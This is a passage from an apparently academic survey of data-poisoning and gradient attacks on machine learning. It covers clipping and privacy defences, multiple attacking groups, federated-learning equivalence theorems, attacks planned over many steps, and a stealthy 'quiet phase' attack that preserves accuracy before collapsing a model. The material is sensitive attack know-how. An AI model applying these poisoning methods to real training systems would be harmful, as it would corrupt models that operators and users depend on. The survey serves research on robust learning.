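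Clipping reduces the largest gradient the attacker can use. Suppose the learner in the running example clips gradients at C = 2 and the clean data follow a normal distribution. A poisoned value of 10 then has no more effect than a value about 2 above the current estimate. The highest average the attacker can maintain falls from 0.5 to about 0.11, so the attacker can no longer reach the target of 0.4. Clipping affects the clean data much less, because few clean points lie more than 2 away from the estimate.

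Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, extended the convergence theorem to DP-SGD. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance from the target after T steps is at most

(1 − ηξₘᵢₙ)ᵀ ‖θ(0) − θ†‖ + (σC/(b ξₘᵢₙ)) × (√d + √(2 ln(1/δ))) × (1 − (1 − ηξₘᵢₙ)ᵀ)

The first part is the original bound, with ξₘᵢₙ now calculated from clipped gradients. The second part is the effect of the noise, where σ sets the noise level relative to C, b is the smallest batch size and d is the number of parameters. This part doesn't shrink to zero with more training, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the model gets arbitrarily close to the target. Raising C lets stronger poisoned gradients through but also increases the noise.

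The bound overstates the effect of noise because the proof adds up the lengths of the noise vectors from successive steps as if they all pointed the same way, whereas independent noise partly cancels. With ηξ = 0.05, as in the running example, cancellation reduces the long-run effect to about a sixth of the bound. However, the theorem may understate how much clipping hinders the group, because it assumes that the group can still find data that steer the model after clipping. Such data may not exist, as the mean example shows, and finding them requires knowing how the company clips.

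Solanki and colleagues then ran experiments on four datasets: the CVs, handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour images (CIFAR-10) and records from a bank's marketing campaigns. They compared ordinary training with six levels of privacy, using three random seeds for each setting. The group again used a fixed signal, such as a bright patch in the corner of an image, and succeeded whenever the model gave an input with that signal the chosen label. On all four datasets, stricter privacy meant that the group needed a larger share of the data to succeed almost every time. The experiments show that clipping and noise hinder a static group, but they don't measure how well an adaptive attacker could compensate.

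The privacy setting also made the company's own model less accurate, by amounts that varied widely. In the table, a lower privacy loss means stricter privacy, and the clipping threshold is the median gradient length early in ordinary training.

| Dataset | Accuracy without privacy | Privacy loss 15 | Privacy loss 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| MNIST | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| CVs | 96% | 86% | 86% |
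| Bank marketing | 82% | 82% | 80% |

Solanki and colleagues conclude that companies can't use privacy methods to prevent a group from having significant influence unless they accept uncompetitive models. The CIFAR-10 results support this well, but the evidence from MNIST and the bank data is weaker, because even the strictest setting lowered performance there by five points or fewer.

### Several groups at once

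The steering formula treats everything the attacker doesn't control as clean data. If two attackers use it without knowing about each other, both cancel the clean gradient. Adding the contributions together leaves

−g₀(θ) + ξ₁(θ − θ₁†) + ξ₂(θ − θ₂†)

The clean gradient now has the wrong sign, so it pushes the model away from what fits the clean data.

This can go wrong even when the attackers have the same target. In the running example, suppose two attackers each control 5% of the batch, and both target 0.4 with ξ = 0.5. Each sends 4 + 10θ. The estimate then rises by 0.04 at every step, even after it passes 0.4. At 0.6 both attackers reach the limit of 10, and the estimate ends up at 1.0. Attackers who recognised the problem could combine their shares and cancel the clean gradient only once. If they did this but had different targets, the model would settle at a weighted average of the two.

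Published work on several groups deals with planted signals instead of steering. Groups with different aims can all succeed at planting signals, because the same classifier can learn one response to a dash in a CV and another to an unusual word. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on each group's success that includes a penalty for competition. For a classifier that fits the mixture perfectly and groups that can change labels, the penalty is the overlap between the signals multiplied by the total size of the groups with other target labels, divided by the group's own size. If the signals never overlap, the penalty is zero however large the other groups are. If a group with 1% of the data faces rivals with other target labels and 3% of the data in total, and up to a tenth of any rival's altered data could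 be mistaken for the group's own signal, the penalty is 0.1 × 3% / 1% = 0.3, which lowers the group's guaranteed success by 30 percentage points.

Members who follow instructions badly can have the same effect as a rival group. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the CV experiment with some members using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong places. In some cases, this reduced success from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and 10% of its members making mistakes did better than a group with 0.5% of the data and 40% making mistakes. The larger group still had more members following the instructions correctly (0.3% of the data, compared with 0.225%), which suggests that the faulty examples did harm rather than having no effect.

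In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derive versions of these bounds that each group can calculate from its own data and whatever it knows about the other groups, which can range from nothing to some combined totals. Other groups can lower a group's guaranteed success, or raise it if their data link the same inputs to the same label. The bounds held for classifiers trained on synthetic data and on US Census data.

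## Which gradients real data can produce

The steering formula gives the gradient an attacker needs, but an attacker who can only supply data must also find examples that produce it. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can adjust 3,072 numbers. The network that Bouaziz and colleagues attack has 1.6 million parameters, and its gradient has an entry for each. One image with a given label can therefore produce only a small fraction of the possible gradients. Averaging over several images makes more gradients reachable, but the adjustable pixel values outnumber the parameters only when the attacker uses more than 500 images.

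An attacker who can send any vector won't necessarily do more harm than one limited to gradients from real data, since attackers rarely need one exact gradient and many gradients may do the same damage.

### What a single example can do in a linear model

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) showed in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* that one example can produce any gradient in some simple models, while no data can produce certain gradients in others.

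Least-squares regression predicts a number y as θ·x, with loss ½(y − θ·x)² and gradient (θ·x − y)x. An attacker can make the gradient equal any vector v by setting x = v and y = θ·v − 1. Data poisoning is therefore as powerful here as a gradient attack, provided nothing limits the values of x and y.

In logistic regression, by contrast, there is a limit to how strongly any example can push the parameters to grow, however extreme its values. Let m = y θ·x be the margin, which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The gradient's inner product with θ is θ·∇ℓ = −m/(1 + exp(m)), which depends only on the margin. A correctly classified example pushes the parameters to grow, making the model more confident. This push is strongest at a margin of about 1.28, where θ·∇ℓ is about −0.28, and fades as the margin increases further.

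This matters when the target model θ† gets the clean data wrong. The clean examples then push the parameters to shrink, with a strength of c = θ†·g₀(θ†), where g₀ is the average clean gradient. To hold the model at θ†, the attacker needs a poisoned share of at least

c / (c + 0.28)

If the target gets every clean example wrong by a margin of 1, then c = 0.73 and the attacker needs 72% of the data. If the margin is only 0.1, the attacker needs 16%. With a plain average, a gradient attack has no such minimum, since the attacker can make up for a small share by sending a longer vector.

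An attacker can still do a lot of damage without reaching its exact target. Lu and colleagues tested a static attack that adjusts poisoned inputs until their gradient cancels the clean gradient at the target model. The learner then trains from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together. For logistic regression on the MNIST digits, the clean model was 92% accurate, and the target model was 71 percentage points less accurate. They estimated that reaching the target would take 1.15 poisoned examples for every clean one, but one for every ten clean examples was enough to lower accuracy by 64 points.

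The same ratio on CIFAR-10 lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a deep network, by 16 points from 95%. With three poisoned examples per hundred clean ones, logistic regression on MNIST lost about 23 points of accuracy, but only 11 when the poisoned images had to stay within the range of the clean data.

### The equivalence theorem

In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that in one kind of federated learning, data poisoning can bring the model arbitrarily close to any target that a gradient attack can reach. Their theorem covers logistic regression despite the limit just described, because the server in their setting does not receive the gradients of individual examples.

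The setting is personalised federated learning. Each client k has a personal model θₖ, fitted to its own data, and all the clients share a model θ. The learner minimises

Σₖ Lₖ(θₖ) + λ Σₖ ‖θ − θₖ‖²

Here Lₖ is the loss on client k's data, and λ controls how closely the personal models must stay to the shared one. In each round, the server sends out the shared model θ, and each client updates its personal model θₖ and returns 2λ(θ − θₖ), the gradient of its penalty term. The server then updates θ using the sum of these vectors. As λ grows, the personal models merge with the shared model and the method becomes ordinary federated learning.

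The server therefore receives only the difference between θ and each personal model. An attacker who can set its personal model to any value can send any vector, even if no single example has that vector as its gradient.

This is possible under an assumption that Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC* learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the asterisk means that they ignore how much data and computation the learning takes. The assumption is that if a client labels enough random inputs according to a preferred model, its personal model will come as close as desired to that model, with probability as near to 1 as desired, whatever the other clients send. They prove that linear and logistic regression satisfy this when Lₖ is a sum over examples, so that a client with more data can outweigh the penalty term.

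The theorem also assumes convex losses, a constant learning rate and a gradient attack whose vectors settle towards a limit. The conversion from gradients to data then works like this:

1. Suppose a gradient attack brings the shared model to θ†, and the attacker's vectors settle at g. The honest clients' vectors at θ† must then add up to −g.
2. The attacker finds a fixed personal model θₐ that would send g when the shared model is at θ†. Solving 2λ(θ† − θₐ) = g gives θₐ = θ† − g/(2λ).
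3. If the attacker always reports from θₐ, all the vectors cancel at θ†. Because the losses are convex, this point is a minimum, so training ends there if the learning rate is small enough.
4. The attacker labels a large set of random inputs with θₐ and lets the ordinary client software train on them. By the learnability assumption, the software learns a personal model close to θₐ, so the shared model ends close to θ†.

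The conversion from data to gradients is the easy direction mentioned earlier.

For example, suppose the model has one parameter, and ten honest clients have so much data that their personal models stay at 0. The shared model settles at the average of all eleven personal models, so an attacker who wants it at 0.4 needs θₐ = 4.4. The theorem also covers an unsquared penalty, λ‖θ − θₖ‖, which limits every client's vector to length λ. The ten honest clients then keep the shared model at 0 whatever the attacker does. The two kinds of attack are still equally strong, as equivalence requires, but neither can move the shared model.

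The poisoned dataset in step 4 is fixed before training, so in this setting a static attacker can produce the same final model as an attacker who sends a new vector every round. But to calculate θₐ, the static attacker must know the honest clients' gradients at the target, and one way to learn them is to run the gradient attack.

### From the theorem to an experiment

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the conversion on MNIST with ten honest clients, each with 6,000 images. The attacker wanted a model that labels each digit as the next one, with 9 labeled as 0. They first ran a gradient attack that estimates the honest clients' total gradient from the previous update, then sends the vector that should bring the shared model closest to the target. From the result, they calculated θₐ and generated images near its decision boundaries, where a label gives the most information about the model.

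With 2,000 of these images against 60,000 honest ones, the shared model adopted the false labels. However, the attacker controlled one client in eleven, and the squared penalty gives each client's personal model equal weight in the shared one. The 2,000 images were enough to train the attacker's own personal model, but poisoning 3% of a pooled dataset might not have the same effect.

The images also contained pixel values outside the valid range. A version with valid pixel values was equally effective but needed far more images. When the learner used the unsquared penalty, even the direct gradient attack failed.

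The theorem mostly doesn't apply to deep networks. Their losses aren't convex, and swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so a client's data can't identify a single preferred model. The theory applies if the earlier layers are fixed and the clients train only a linear last layer. The attacker would then need inputs that the earlier layers turn into the required internal vectors. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that generative networks could sometimes produce such inputs.

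### An impossibility result for poisoned data

Researchers had already proved limits on how well any learner can resist gradient attacks when honest clients disagree. The equivalence theorem extends these limits to data poisoning.

Suppose F of N clients are malicious, and let D be the largest distance between any two honest clients' preferred models. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee a shared model within C × D of the average of the honest clients' preferred models if at least half the clients are malicious, or if C is smaller than F/(N − F).

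The second limit arises because the server can't tell which clients are malicious, so the same data can have different correct answers. For example, seven of ten clients might supply data that fit a model of 0, and three might supply data that fit a model of 1, while the server knows only that up to three are malicious. If the three outliers are malicious, the honest clients all agree and the server must return 0. If three of the seven are malicious instead, the honest clients are four at 0 and three at 1. Their average is 3/7, so returning 0 would be wrong by 3/7 of the distance between the two models.

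The malicious clients here send ordinary data. They don't need to use invalid examples or see the model, because the harm comes from heterogeneity, the differences between honest clients.

### Searching for images that match a malicious gradient

Bouaziz and colleagues studied the harder case of deep networks experimentally. They used gradient inversion, a method from privacy research that reconstructs training images from the gradients those images produced. Unlike those gradients, a malicious gradient may not match any image, so the search can only look for the image whose gradient is closest.

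Their attacker knows the current parameters, the update rule and the aggregation rule at every step. It doesn't see the clean batch, but it has a separate set of images from the same distribution. At each step, it does the following:

1. It uses its own images to estimate the clean gradient and chooses a malicious gradient to imitate.
2. It adjusts the pixels of its poisoned images so that their average gradient comes as close as possible to the malicious one.
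3. It forces the pixels back into the valid range after each adjustment and adds the finished images to the learner's next batch.

Bouaziz and colleagues ran their main experiments on the network with 1.6 million parameters, training it on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs with poisoned shares from 1% to 48%. They ran each setting four times, with different starting parameters and data splits. They tried three malicious gradients. The first reverses the learner's direction. The second is meant to stall the learner by making the combined gradient perpendicular to the clean one. The third, known as "Little is Enough", shifts the clean gradient by a carefully limited amount.

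At a 1% share, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and averaging, poisoned images imitating the "Little is Enough" gradient made three of the four runs diverge. Images imitating the other two gradients slowed training slightly at most. All the poisoned images had valid pixel values. When Bouaziz and colleagues sent the malicious gradients directly at the same share, all three reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. So data poisoning could match the worst effect of a gradient attack, but much less reliably.

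The learner's update rule made a large difference. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain SGD, scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Direct gradient attacks still reduced a model trained with Adam to chance accuracy, but poisoned images only slowed its learning.

| Poisoned share, with Adam | Best accuracy, reversed gradient | Epoch reached | Best accuracy, "Little is Enough" | Epoch reached |
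|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.1% | 4 | 67.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 66.4% | 5 | 66.3% | 6 |
| 10% | 63.6% | 19 | 65.7% | 10 |
| 20% | 61.2% | 34 | 62.1% | 22 |

However, Adam didn't protect a small vision transformer, a different type of image network. Images imitating the reversed and perpendicular gradients made the model useless when their share of the data was high enough.

Robust aggregation also gave only partial protection. Multi-Krum, which discards gradients far from the rest, was set to tolerate a poisoned share of 10%. When the share was 5%, it still accepted about 91% of the images that imitated the "Little is Enough" attack, and accuracy fell sharply.

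Bouaziz and colleagues compared images with unrestricted pixel values, images with valid pixels, and images that had to stay very close to a real one, and found that each tighter limit weakened the attack. This fits the MNIST results of Lu and colleagues. It also means that the 1% figure applies only to a learner that accepts any image with valid pixels, even one that looks like noise.

The attack also requires unusual access, because the attacker must read the exact parameters before every gradient step and get new images into every batch. An attacker who controls only a federated client's data can't react between local steps, so the setting matches federated learning only if each round consists of a single step. Bouaziz and colleagues list two next tests: giving the attacker a substitute model instead of the real parameters, and limiting how many times the attacker can make new poison.

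They had suspected that earlier data poisoning looked weak partly because attackers prepared it only once, while gradient attackers could respond at every step. Their results are consistent with this, but isolating the effect of reacting would require a comparison with a static version of the same attack on the same network. Their network also scored only about 67% when trained normally with Adam, and larger models may behave differently.

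### Error on the training data

Under a robust aggregation rule, the comparison depends on which error one measures. A model has optimisation error when training fails to find a good fit to the honest clients' data, and generalisation error when the fit doesn't carry over to new data.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, found no difference between the two kinds of attack in how the optimisation error grows. If f of n clients are malicious, the lowest error that any method can guarantee against data poisoning is of order

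(f/n) × ζ²/μ

where ζ² measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ from their average, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. A method that combines momentum, a running average of past gradients, with a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging, keeps the error to the same order even against gradient attacks. The lower limit comes from the same kind of ambiguity as the ten-client example. Poisoned clients can look like honest clients with unusual data, and the freedom to send arbitrary vectors doesn't raise the order of the error any further.

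"The same order" still allows large practical differences. With ten clients, one of them malicious, the constants in the proofs make the upper limit more than 100 times the lower one.

### Error on new data

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that gradient attacks can increase generalisation error more than data poisoning can. Their proof uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much a learner's result depends on any one training example.

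A learner is s-uniformly stable if, for any two honest datasets that are identical except for one example, the models it trains on them differ in expected loss by at most s on every possible test example. Its average loss on new data then differs from its average loss on the training data by at most s, because a model that barely changes when one training example is replaced can't have fitted that example much better than a new one.

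Boudou and colleagues study a robust aggregation rule that averages the n − f client gradients that agree best with one another. They assume a convex loss whose gradient never exceeds length C for any permitted example. After T steps with learning rate η, poisoned data add at most

2ηC²T × f/(n − f)

to the instability, and there are cases in which the addition really is of this order. With a gradient attack, and at least a third of the clients malicious, the addition can be of order ηC²T × √(f/(n − 2f)). The table gives the two rates for 15 clients, without their constant factors.

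| Malicious clients out of 15 | Poisoned data, f/(n − f) | Gradient attack, √(f/(n − 2f)) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 |

The rate for poisoned data stays below 1, while the rate for gradient attacks keeps growing with the number of clients as the malicious share approaches a half. In simulations with 15 clients, the gradient attack also caused more generalisation error when fewer than a third were malicious. It is an open question whether the two rates differ in that range or only the constants do.

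In the attack used in the proof, half of the honest clients push the model in one direction with full strength C, and the other half push it in the opposite direction. The malicious clients send somewhat longer vectors in one of these directions, so the rule keeps these vectors and discards those of the honest clients on the other side. The malicious clients also watch the messages to the server. If a single honest example changes, they detect the slight difference in the messages and switch direction, which means that this one example determines where the model ends up.

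### How the results fit together

The 2022 equivalence theorem is about where an attacker can hold the shared model when the server adds up the clients' vectors and the attacker can use unlimited data. Lu and colleagues found a limit for logistic regression because their attacker has a fixed share of one pooled dataset. In the 2024 result, the honest clients draw fresh examples at every step, so there is no fixed training set to overfit. Boudou and colleagues point out that their clients reuse training sets collected beforehand, and that the 2022 theorem doesn't cover robust aggregation.

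Their comparison also gives the gradient attacker two advantages. It can send vectors of any length, and it can react during training, whereas the data poisoner must fix its data before training starts. Their theorem therefore doesn't directly show how much harm an adaptive data poisoner could do.

A small change to their proof gives an answer for the convex case, though this modified version is not a published result. It compares two training runs that differ in one honest example. In each run, the rule averages n − f gradients and leaves out f, so at every step at least n − 3f honest clients are included in both runs. With a small enough learning rate, their gradients don't increase the distance between the two models. At most 2f other gradients remain in each average. Each has norm at most C, even if the attacker chooses new data at every step, so the poisoning term is at most 2f/(n −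 f) instead of f/(n − f).

Reacting to the model can therefore at most double the bound for data poisoning. When nearly half the clients are malicious, gradient attacks do much more harm than data poisoning, and this difference must depend on vectors longer than any permitted example could produce. Boudou and colleagues suggest that clients could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, to show that their updates come from valid data they committed to in advance, without revealing the data. This would prevent gradient attacks and stop clients from choosing new poison during training, but a client could still commit to poisoned data at the start.

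## Planning the poison over many steps

An attacker who acts throughout training can choose each poisoned example for its effect on the next model or for its effect on the whole training run. These two goals can lead to very different choices. Larger changes to the data immediately increase the risk of detection, but their effect on the model lasts for many steps.

The mean-estimation example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose η = 0.1, every clean number is 0, and the attacker can now replace every number instead of 5% of them. The attacker wants the estimate to be 1. Its penalty at each step is the square of the number it sends plus the squared distance between the new estimate and 1. If it leaves the data alone, the penalty is 1 per step.

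A greedy attacker minimises the cost of the current step. Each value it sends raises the next estimate by only a tenth of that value, so large values don't look worthwhile. It sends about 0.1 each time, the estimate settles at about 0.09, and the cost falls only to 0.83 per step.

But sending a 1 also raises all the later estimates, by amounts that eventually add up to 1. An attacker that accounts for all these effects holds the estimate at 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.5 per step. It reaches that point with the smallest total penalty by sending 0.69 first and gradually coming down to 0.5. Its penalty at the first step is about 1.35, which is more than if it did nothing.

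### The attack as a control problem

Engineers have long studied how to steer a system cheaply when each action affects everything that follows. Zhang and colleagues put online data poisoning in this form, as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- The state is the current model together with the next clean example, (θ(t), z(t)).
- The action is the example z′(t) that the attacker passes to the learner in place of z(t).
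- The transition has a predictable half and a random half. The update rule turns θ(t) and z′(t) into θ(t+1), and the next clean example arrives at random.
- The cost of a step is λ × (distance from the goal) + (size of the change from z(t) to z′(t)), where λ sets how much the attacker cares about its goal.

The first term depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker has a target model θ†, the term is the distance ‖θ − θ†‖. If the attacker wants to ruin a good model, it is minus the distance from that model, so it falls as the learner moves away. For a backdoor, it is the loss on examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen label.

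The attacker adds up the costs of all future steps, multiplying the cost t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts a little over a third as much as the same cost now. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the best policy has the lowest expected total cost. The attacker can't calculate this expected total exactly because it doesn't know the distribution of the clean data.

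### Planning ahead and executing one action

Zhang and colleagues get around this by planning again at every step:

1. The attacker treats the clean examples it has seen so far as an estimate of the distribution, and draws h examples from them as an imagined future.
2. It searches for the h poisoned examples that would minimise the total cost if that future came true, using the update rule to calculate how the model would respond.
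3. It sends only the first of these and throws the rest away.
4. When the next real example arrives, it updates its estimate and starts again from the new model.

Control engineers call this model predictive control. Discarding most of the plan makes sense because it depends on assumptions about the future, and the attacker will soon know more. With h = 1, the method becomes the greedy attack.

In the second method, the attacker plans in advance by training two neural networks on simulated runs. The first proposes a poisoned example for any state. The second estimates the future cost of that example, and the attacker uses the estimate to improve the first network's proposals. In the experiments on real data, the attacker trained both networks once, using 1,000 clean examples collected before the attack, and then used the first network without retraining it. The attacker is still adaptive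 because the poisoned examples depend on each new model. This method doesn't need a formula for the update rule, but the attacker still needs a learner to practise on.

In the earlier toy experiment with two cluster centres, a greedy attack reduced the total cost by only 7%. The learned policy did almost exactly as well as replanning, which came within 1% of the clairvoyant attacker.

Zhang and colleagues then ran ten tests on real data, including banknotes, sonar signals and handwritten digits. Half used logistic regression and half used clustering. The greedy attack did only slightly better than no attack in all ten. Replanning matched the clairvoyant attacker in the seven tests where it looked 80 steps ahead. In the other three, a limit on computing time restricted it to 20 steps, and the learned policy did better. The attackers who planned made large changes early. In several of the logistic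 regression tests, their running total was higher than the greedy attacker's after about 50 steps but later fell below it.

These problems were small, with at most 30 input dimensions and 300 steps. Even so, the replanning attacker had up to 24 hours for the 300 steps, or nearly five minutes per example. If examples arrived faster, the attacker would have to plan over a shorter horizon or use a policy learned in advance.

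### The cost of not knowing the distribution

Zhang and colleagues also bound how much the attacker loses by planning with an estimated distribution. Let e be the total difference between the estimated and true distributions, on a scale from 0 to 2, and let c be the largest possible cost of one step. If the attacker finds the best policy for its estimate, it pays at most

γce / (1 − γ)²

more than the best policy for the true distribution. When the data come from a finite set of possible examples, e shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observed examples n grows.

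The bound is very loose for a patient attacker. With γ = 0.99, it equals 9,900 × c × e, but the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 × c, so the bound is informative only if e is below about 0.01. For a dataset of 1,000 distinct examples, the theorem requires about 14 million observations to guarantee an e that small with 95% confidence. In the experiments, the attackers did nearly as well as a clairvoyant one after about a thousand observations. The case that an attacker can plan in practice without knowing the distribution therefore depends on those experiments, all of which used streams with an unchanging distribution.

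### When a one-step rule is enough

An attacker can improve on the poor results of the greedy attack without simulating the future at every step. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, found that a greedy attacker can do nearly as well as a clairvoyant one if it puts enough weight on the next model's distance from the goal. Their attacker minimises the cost of the current change plus this weighted distance. Before attacking, it tries different weights on simulated streams and picks the one with the lowest long-run cost.

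In the mean-estimation example, the right weight is 1/η = 10, because each poisoned number's total effect is ten times its effect on the next estimate. With this weight, the greedy attacker also settles at 0.5. Its path there isn't optimal, since it starts by sending 0.91 instead of 0.69, but the difference matters little in a long run.

Margiotta and colleagues work in a teacher-student setup, a common way of studying learning mathematically. A "teacher" model supplies the correct labels, and a "student" model with the same structure learns from them. The attacker has its own target model and replaces each correct label y with

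(1 − a) y + a y*

where y* is the target model's label. When a = 0, the label is unchanged, and when a = 1, it is the attacker's label. The attacker pays for large values of a, in proportion to a constant C. A low C means a strong attack, so they measure attack strength as 1/C.

They compared the calibrated greedy attack with three others: a constant attack that uses the same a at every step, a policy learned by reinforcement learning, and a clairvoyant attack. With one example per step and C = 1, the constant attack had the highest long-run cost, even though they chose the best constant by simulation. The greedy attack came just behind the clairvoyant one and needed much less computation than reinforcement learning. For a neural network with one hidden layer, the clairvoyant calculation was infeasible, and the reinforcement learner could handle only the parameters of the last layer.

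### A sudden fall in accuracy

For a linear student and very large batches, Margiotta and colleagues solved the problem exactly. The student settles at a fraction

1 / (C + 1)

of the way from the teacher to the attacker's target. The best long-run value of a is this same fraction at every step, so in this limit a constant attack eventually does as well as any other.

As C falls, the student's parameters change smoothly, but its accuracy drops abruptly. Suppose the attacker's target is the teacher with the signs of its parameters flipped, so that it reverses every classification. The student's parameters then settle at (C − 1)/(C + 1) times the teacher's. At C = 1.1, this factor is about +0.05, and the student still classifies everything as the teacher does, because a linear classifier uses only the sign of its output. At C = 0.9, the factor is about −0.05, and the student gets everything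 wrong, so accuracy drops from 100% to 0% as C passes 1.

With smaller batches, the model fluctuates from step to step, which makes the fall more gradual. Small batches also help the greedy attacker. For normally distributed inputs and batches of P examples, the average student settles at a fraction

1 / (CP/(P + 2) + 1)

of the way to the target. With C = 1, that is 0.75 for single examples, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.5 for very large batches. The reason is that the attacker in this version uses one value of a for the whole batch, which can't suit every example in it. If the attacker chooses a separately for each example, the fraction is 0.75 whatever the batch size.

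So far the attacker has been able to alter every label. If it controls only a share ε of a large batch and doesn't account for the clean examples, the fraction becomes 1/(C/ε + 1). With ε = 0.05, the cost constant C has to fall below 0.05 before the student passes the halfway point. The attacker is then sending labels with the opposite sign to the correct ones and 19 times their size, which is the same factor, (1−ε)/ε, as in the steering formula. A learner that accepts only the labels +1 and −1 would reject labels this large.

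The sharp fall also appeared in experiments on real images, where the attacker could again alter every label. Margiotta and colleagues used the calibrated greedy attack on four undefended classifiers that told 1s from 7s in MNIST or cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Two were small models trained in full. The other two were the deep networks VGG11 and ResNet-18, with only the last layer retrained. The accuracy of all four collapsed once C fell below a critical value.

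### Choosing places in a known stream

An attacker that knows the whole stream, as in Wang and Chaudhuri, can calculate the long-term effect of each change exactly. It uses the chain rule, multiplying together the sensitivity of each later model to the one before it. It then moves its chosen examples in small steps in the direction that most helps the attack, keeping them inside the feasible set.

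The hard part is deciding which K examples to change, since there are far too many combinations to try. Wang and Chaudhuri tested three shortcuts:

- The incremental attack repeatedly finds the example whose change would help most, adjusts it slightly and recalculates, until it has altered K examples. It is greedy about places in the stream, but it does count the effect on later models.
- The interval attack alters K consecutive examples. It tries this block at many places along the stream and keeps the best.
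- The teach-and-reinforce attack spends part of its budget on the first examples in the stream and spaces the rest evenly over what remains. It tries several ways of dividing the budget.

The best places for the poison depend on both the learning rate and the attacker's objective. In the table, the learning rate at step t is constant, proportional to 1/√t (slow decay) or proportional to 1/t (fast decay). The percentages give the share of the budget that teach-and-reinforce most often used at the start. Where there are two, they come from different datasets.

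| Learning rate | Objective | Incremental | Interval | Teach-and-reinforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Final model | End | End | 0% |
| Constant | All models | Start, or spread out | Start | 25% or 75% |
| Slow decay | Final model | End | End | 0% |
| Slow decay | All models | Start, or spread out | Start | 0% or 75% |
| Fast decay | Final model | Start | Start | 75% |
| Fast decay | All models | Start | Start | 75% |

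When the learning rate decays fast, the attacks concentrate on the start of the stream, even when only the final model matters. Over the 400-example streams used in the tests, the learning rate falls 400-fold under fast decay and 20-fold under slow decay. Under fast decay, the later steps are too small to undo the effect of the first examples. All three attacks were also most effective against fast decay, and Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that this is because the models depend so heavily on a few early examples.

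They tested the attacks on linear classifiers, using synthetic data, two image datasets and a spam dataset. The incremental and interval attacks generally did the most damage to the final model, while teach-and-reinforce did the most damage to the whole sequence of models. Except on the synthetic data, these attacks clearly outperformed two simpler ones: flipping labels, and taking examples from an attack designed for a fixed dataset and inserting them at random places in the stream. This shows that planning for the order of the stream helps, but it doesn't show whether watching the model does.

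### A quiet phase before a collapse

An attacker may also want to hide its progress, because an operator who sees accuracy decline gradually can stop the training. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that leaves accuracy almost unchanged for hundreds of steps and then ruins the model in a single step.

A gradient step on a batch B changes the loss on other data by approximately

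−η ∇L(other data) · ∇L(B)

In ordinary training, the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, so their product is positive and the loss falls. During the quiet phase, the attacker moves the model to a point where the product is strongly negative for one particular batch, called the trigger batch. To do this, the attacker chooses poisoned data whose gradient partly resembles that of clean data, which preserves accuracy, and partly pushes the parameters towards values where the product is lower. The trigger batch can consist of ordinary, unaltered data and, unlike a backdoor trigger, it damages the model during training.

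Pang and colleagues first tested this as data poisoning, on a ResNet-18 network that had already reached 83.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 10% of its range. Without preparation, a single poisoned batch lowered accuracy by about 3 points. After a quiet phase, accuracy was 81.2%, and the trigger batch lowered it to 70.1%, a drop of 11 points. Raising the learner's momentum setting during the quiet phase increased the drop to 12 points, but an attacker who only supplies data can't change that setting. In a separate test, the attacker altered only a tenth of each batch, and the drop was about 6 points.

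The paper is best known for a much larger collapse, caused by a gradient attack in simulated federated learning. After 1,000 quiet preparatory steps, accuracy was 82.1%. One update on a clean trigger batch then reduced it to 27.7%, even though the server limited the length of the gradient. Under the same limit, a single poisoned update without preparation reduced accuracy only to about 70%.

The damage grew with the length of the quiet phase. In another set of runs with a clean trigger batch, the accuracy after the trigger was:

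| Quiet steps | Accuracy after the trigger batch |
|---|---|
| 50 | 84% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 500 | 42% |

The attacker in this simulation was powerful. It knew the honest clients' gradients and could subtract them from its own, and the server limited only the combined gradient, so controlling one client in a hundred was enough.

On MNIST, 200 quiet steps followed by the trigger batch left the model with 22% accuracy, compared with 98% after an ordinary poisoned batch. Pang and colleagues discuss this result with the gradient attacks but also give a limit on pixel changes, so it isn't clear whether the attack altered gradients or images.

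If an operator restored the model from one step before a collapse, it would still be sensitive to the trigger batch, and the attacker could use the same batch again. To recover safely, the operator would need a copy from before the quiet phase, but might not be able to tell from the accuracy record when that phase began.

### Learned attacks on federated learning

In federated learning, the attacker doesn't see the clean data directly, so it first has to work out what the other clients' data look like. Li, Sun and Zheng (2022), in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, showed how it can do this using only what the server sends out. Theirs is a gradient attack aimed at lowering overall accuracy:

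1. The malicious clients apply gradient inversion to the changes between successive models from the server, which gives them an estimate of the clients' combined data.
2. They use the estimate to build a simulator of the whole federated system.
3. They train a policy in the simulator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for long-term damage.
4. They use the policy in the real system to choose the vectors they send.

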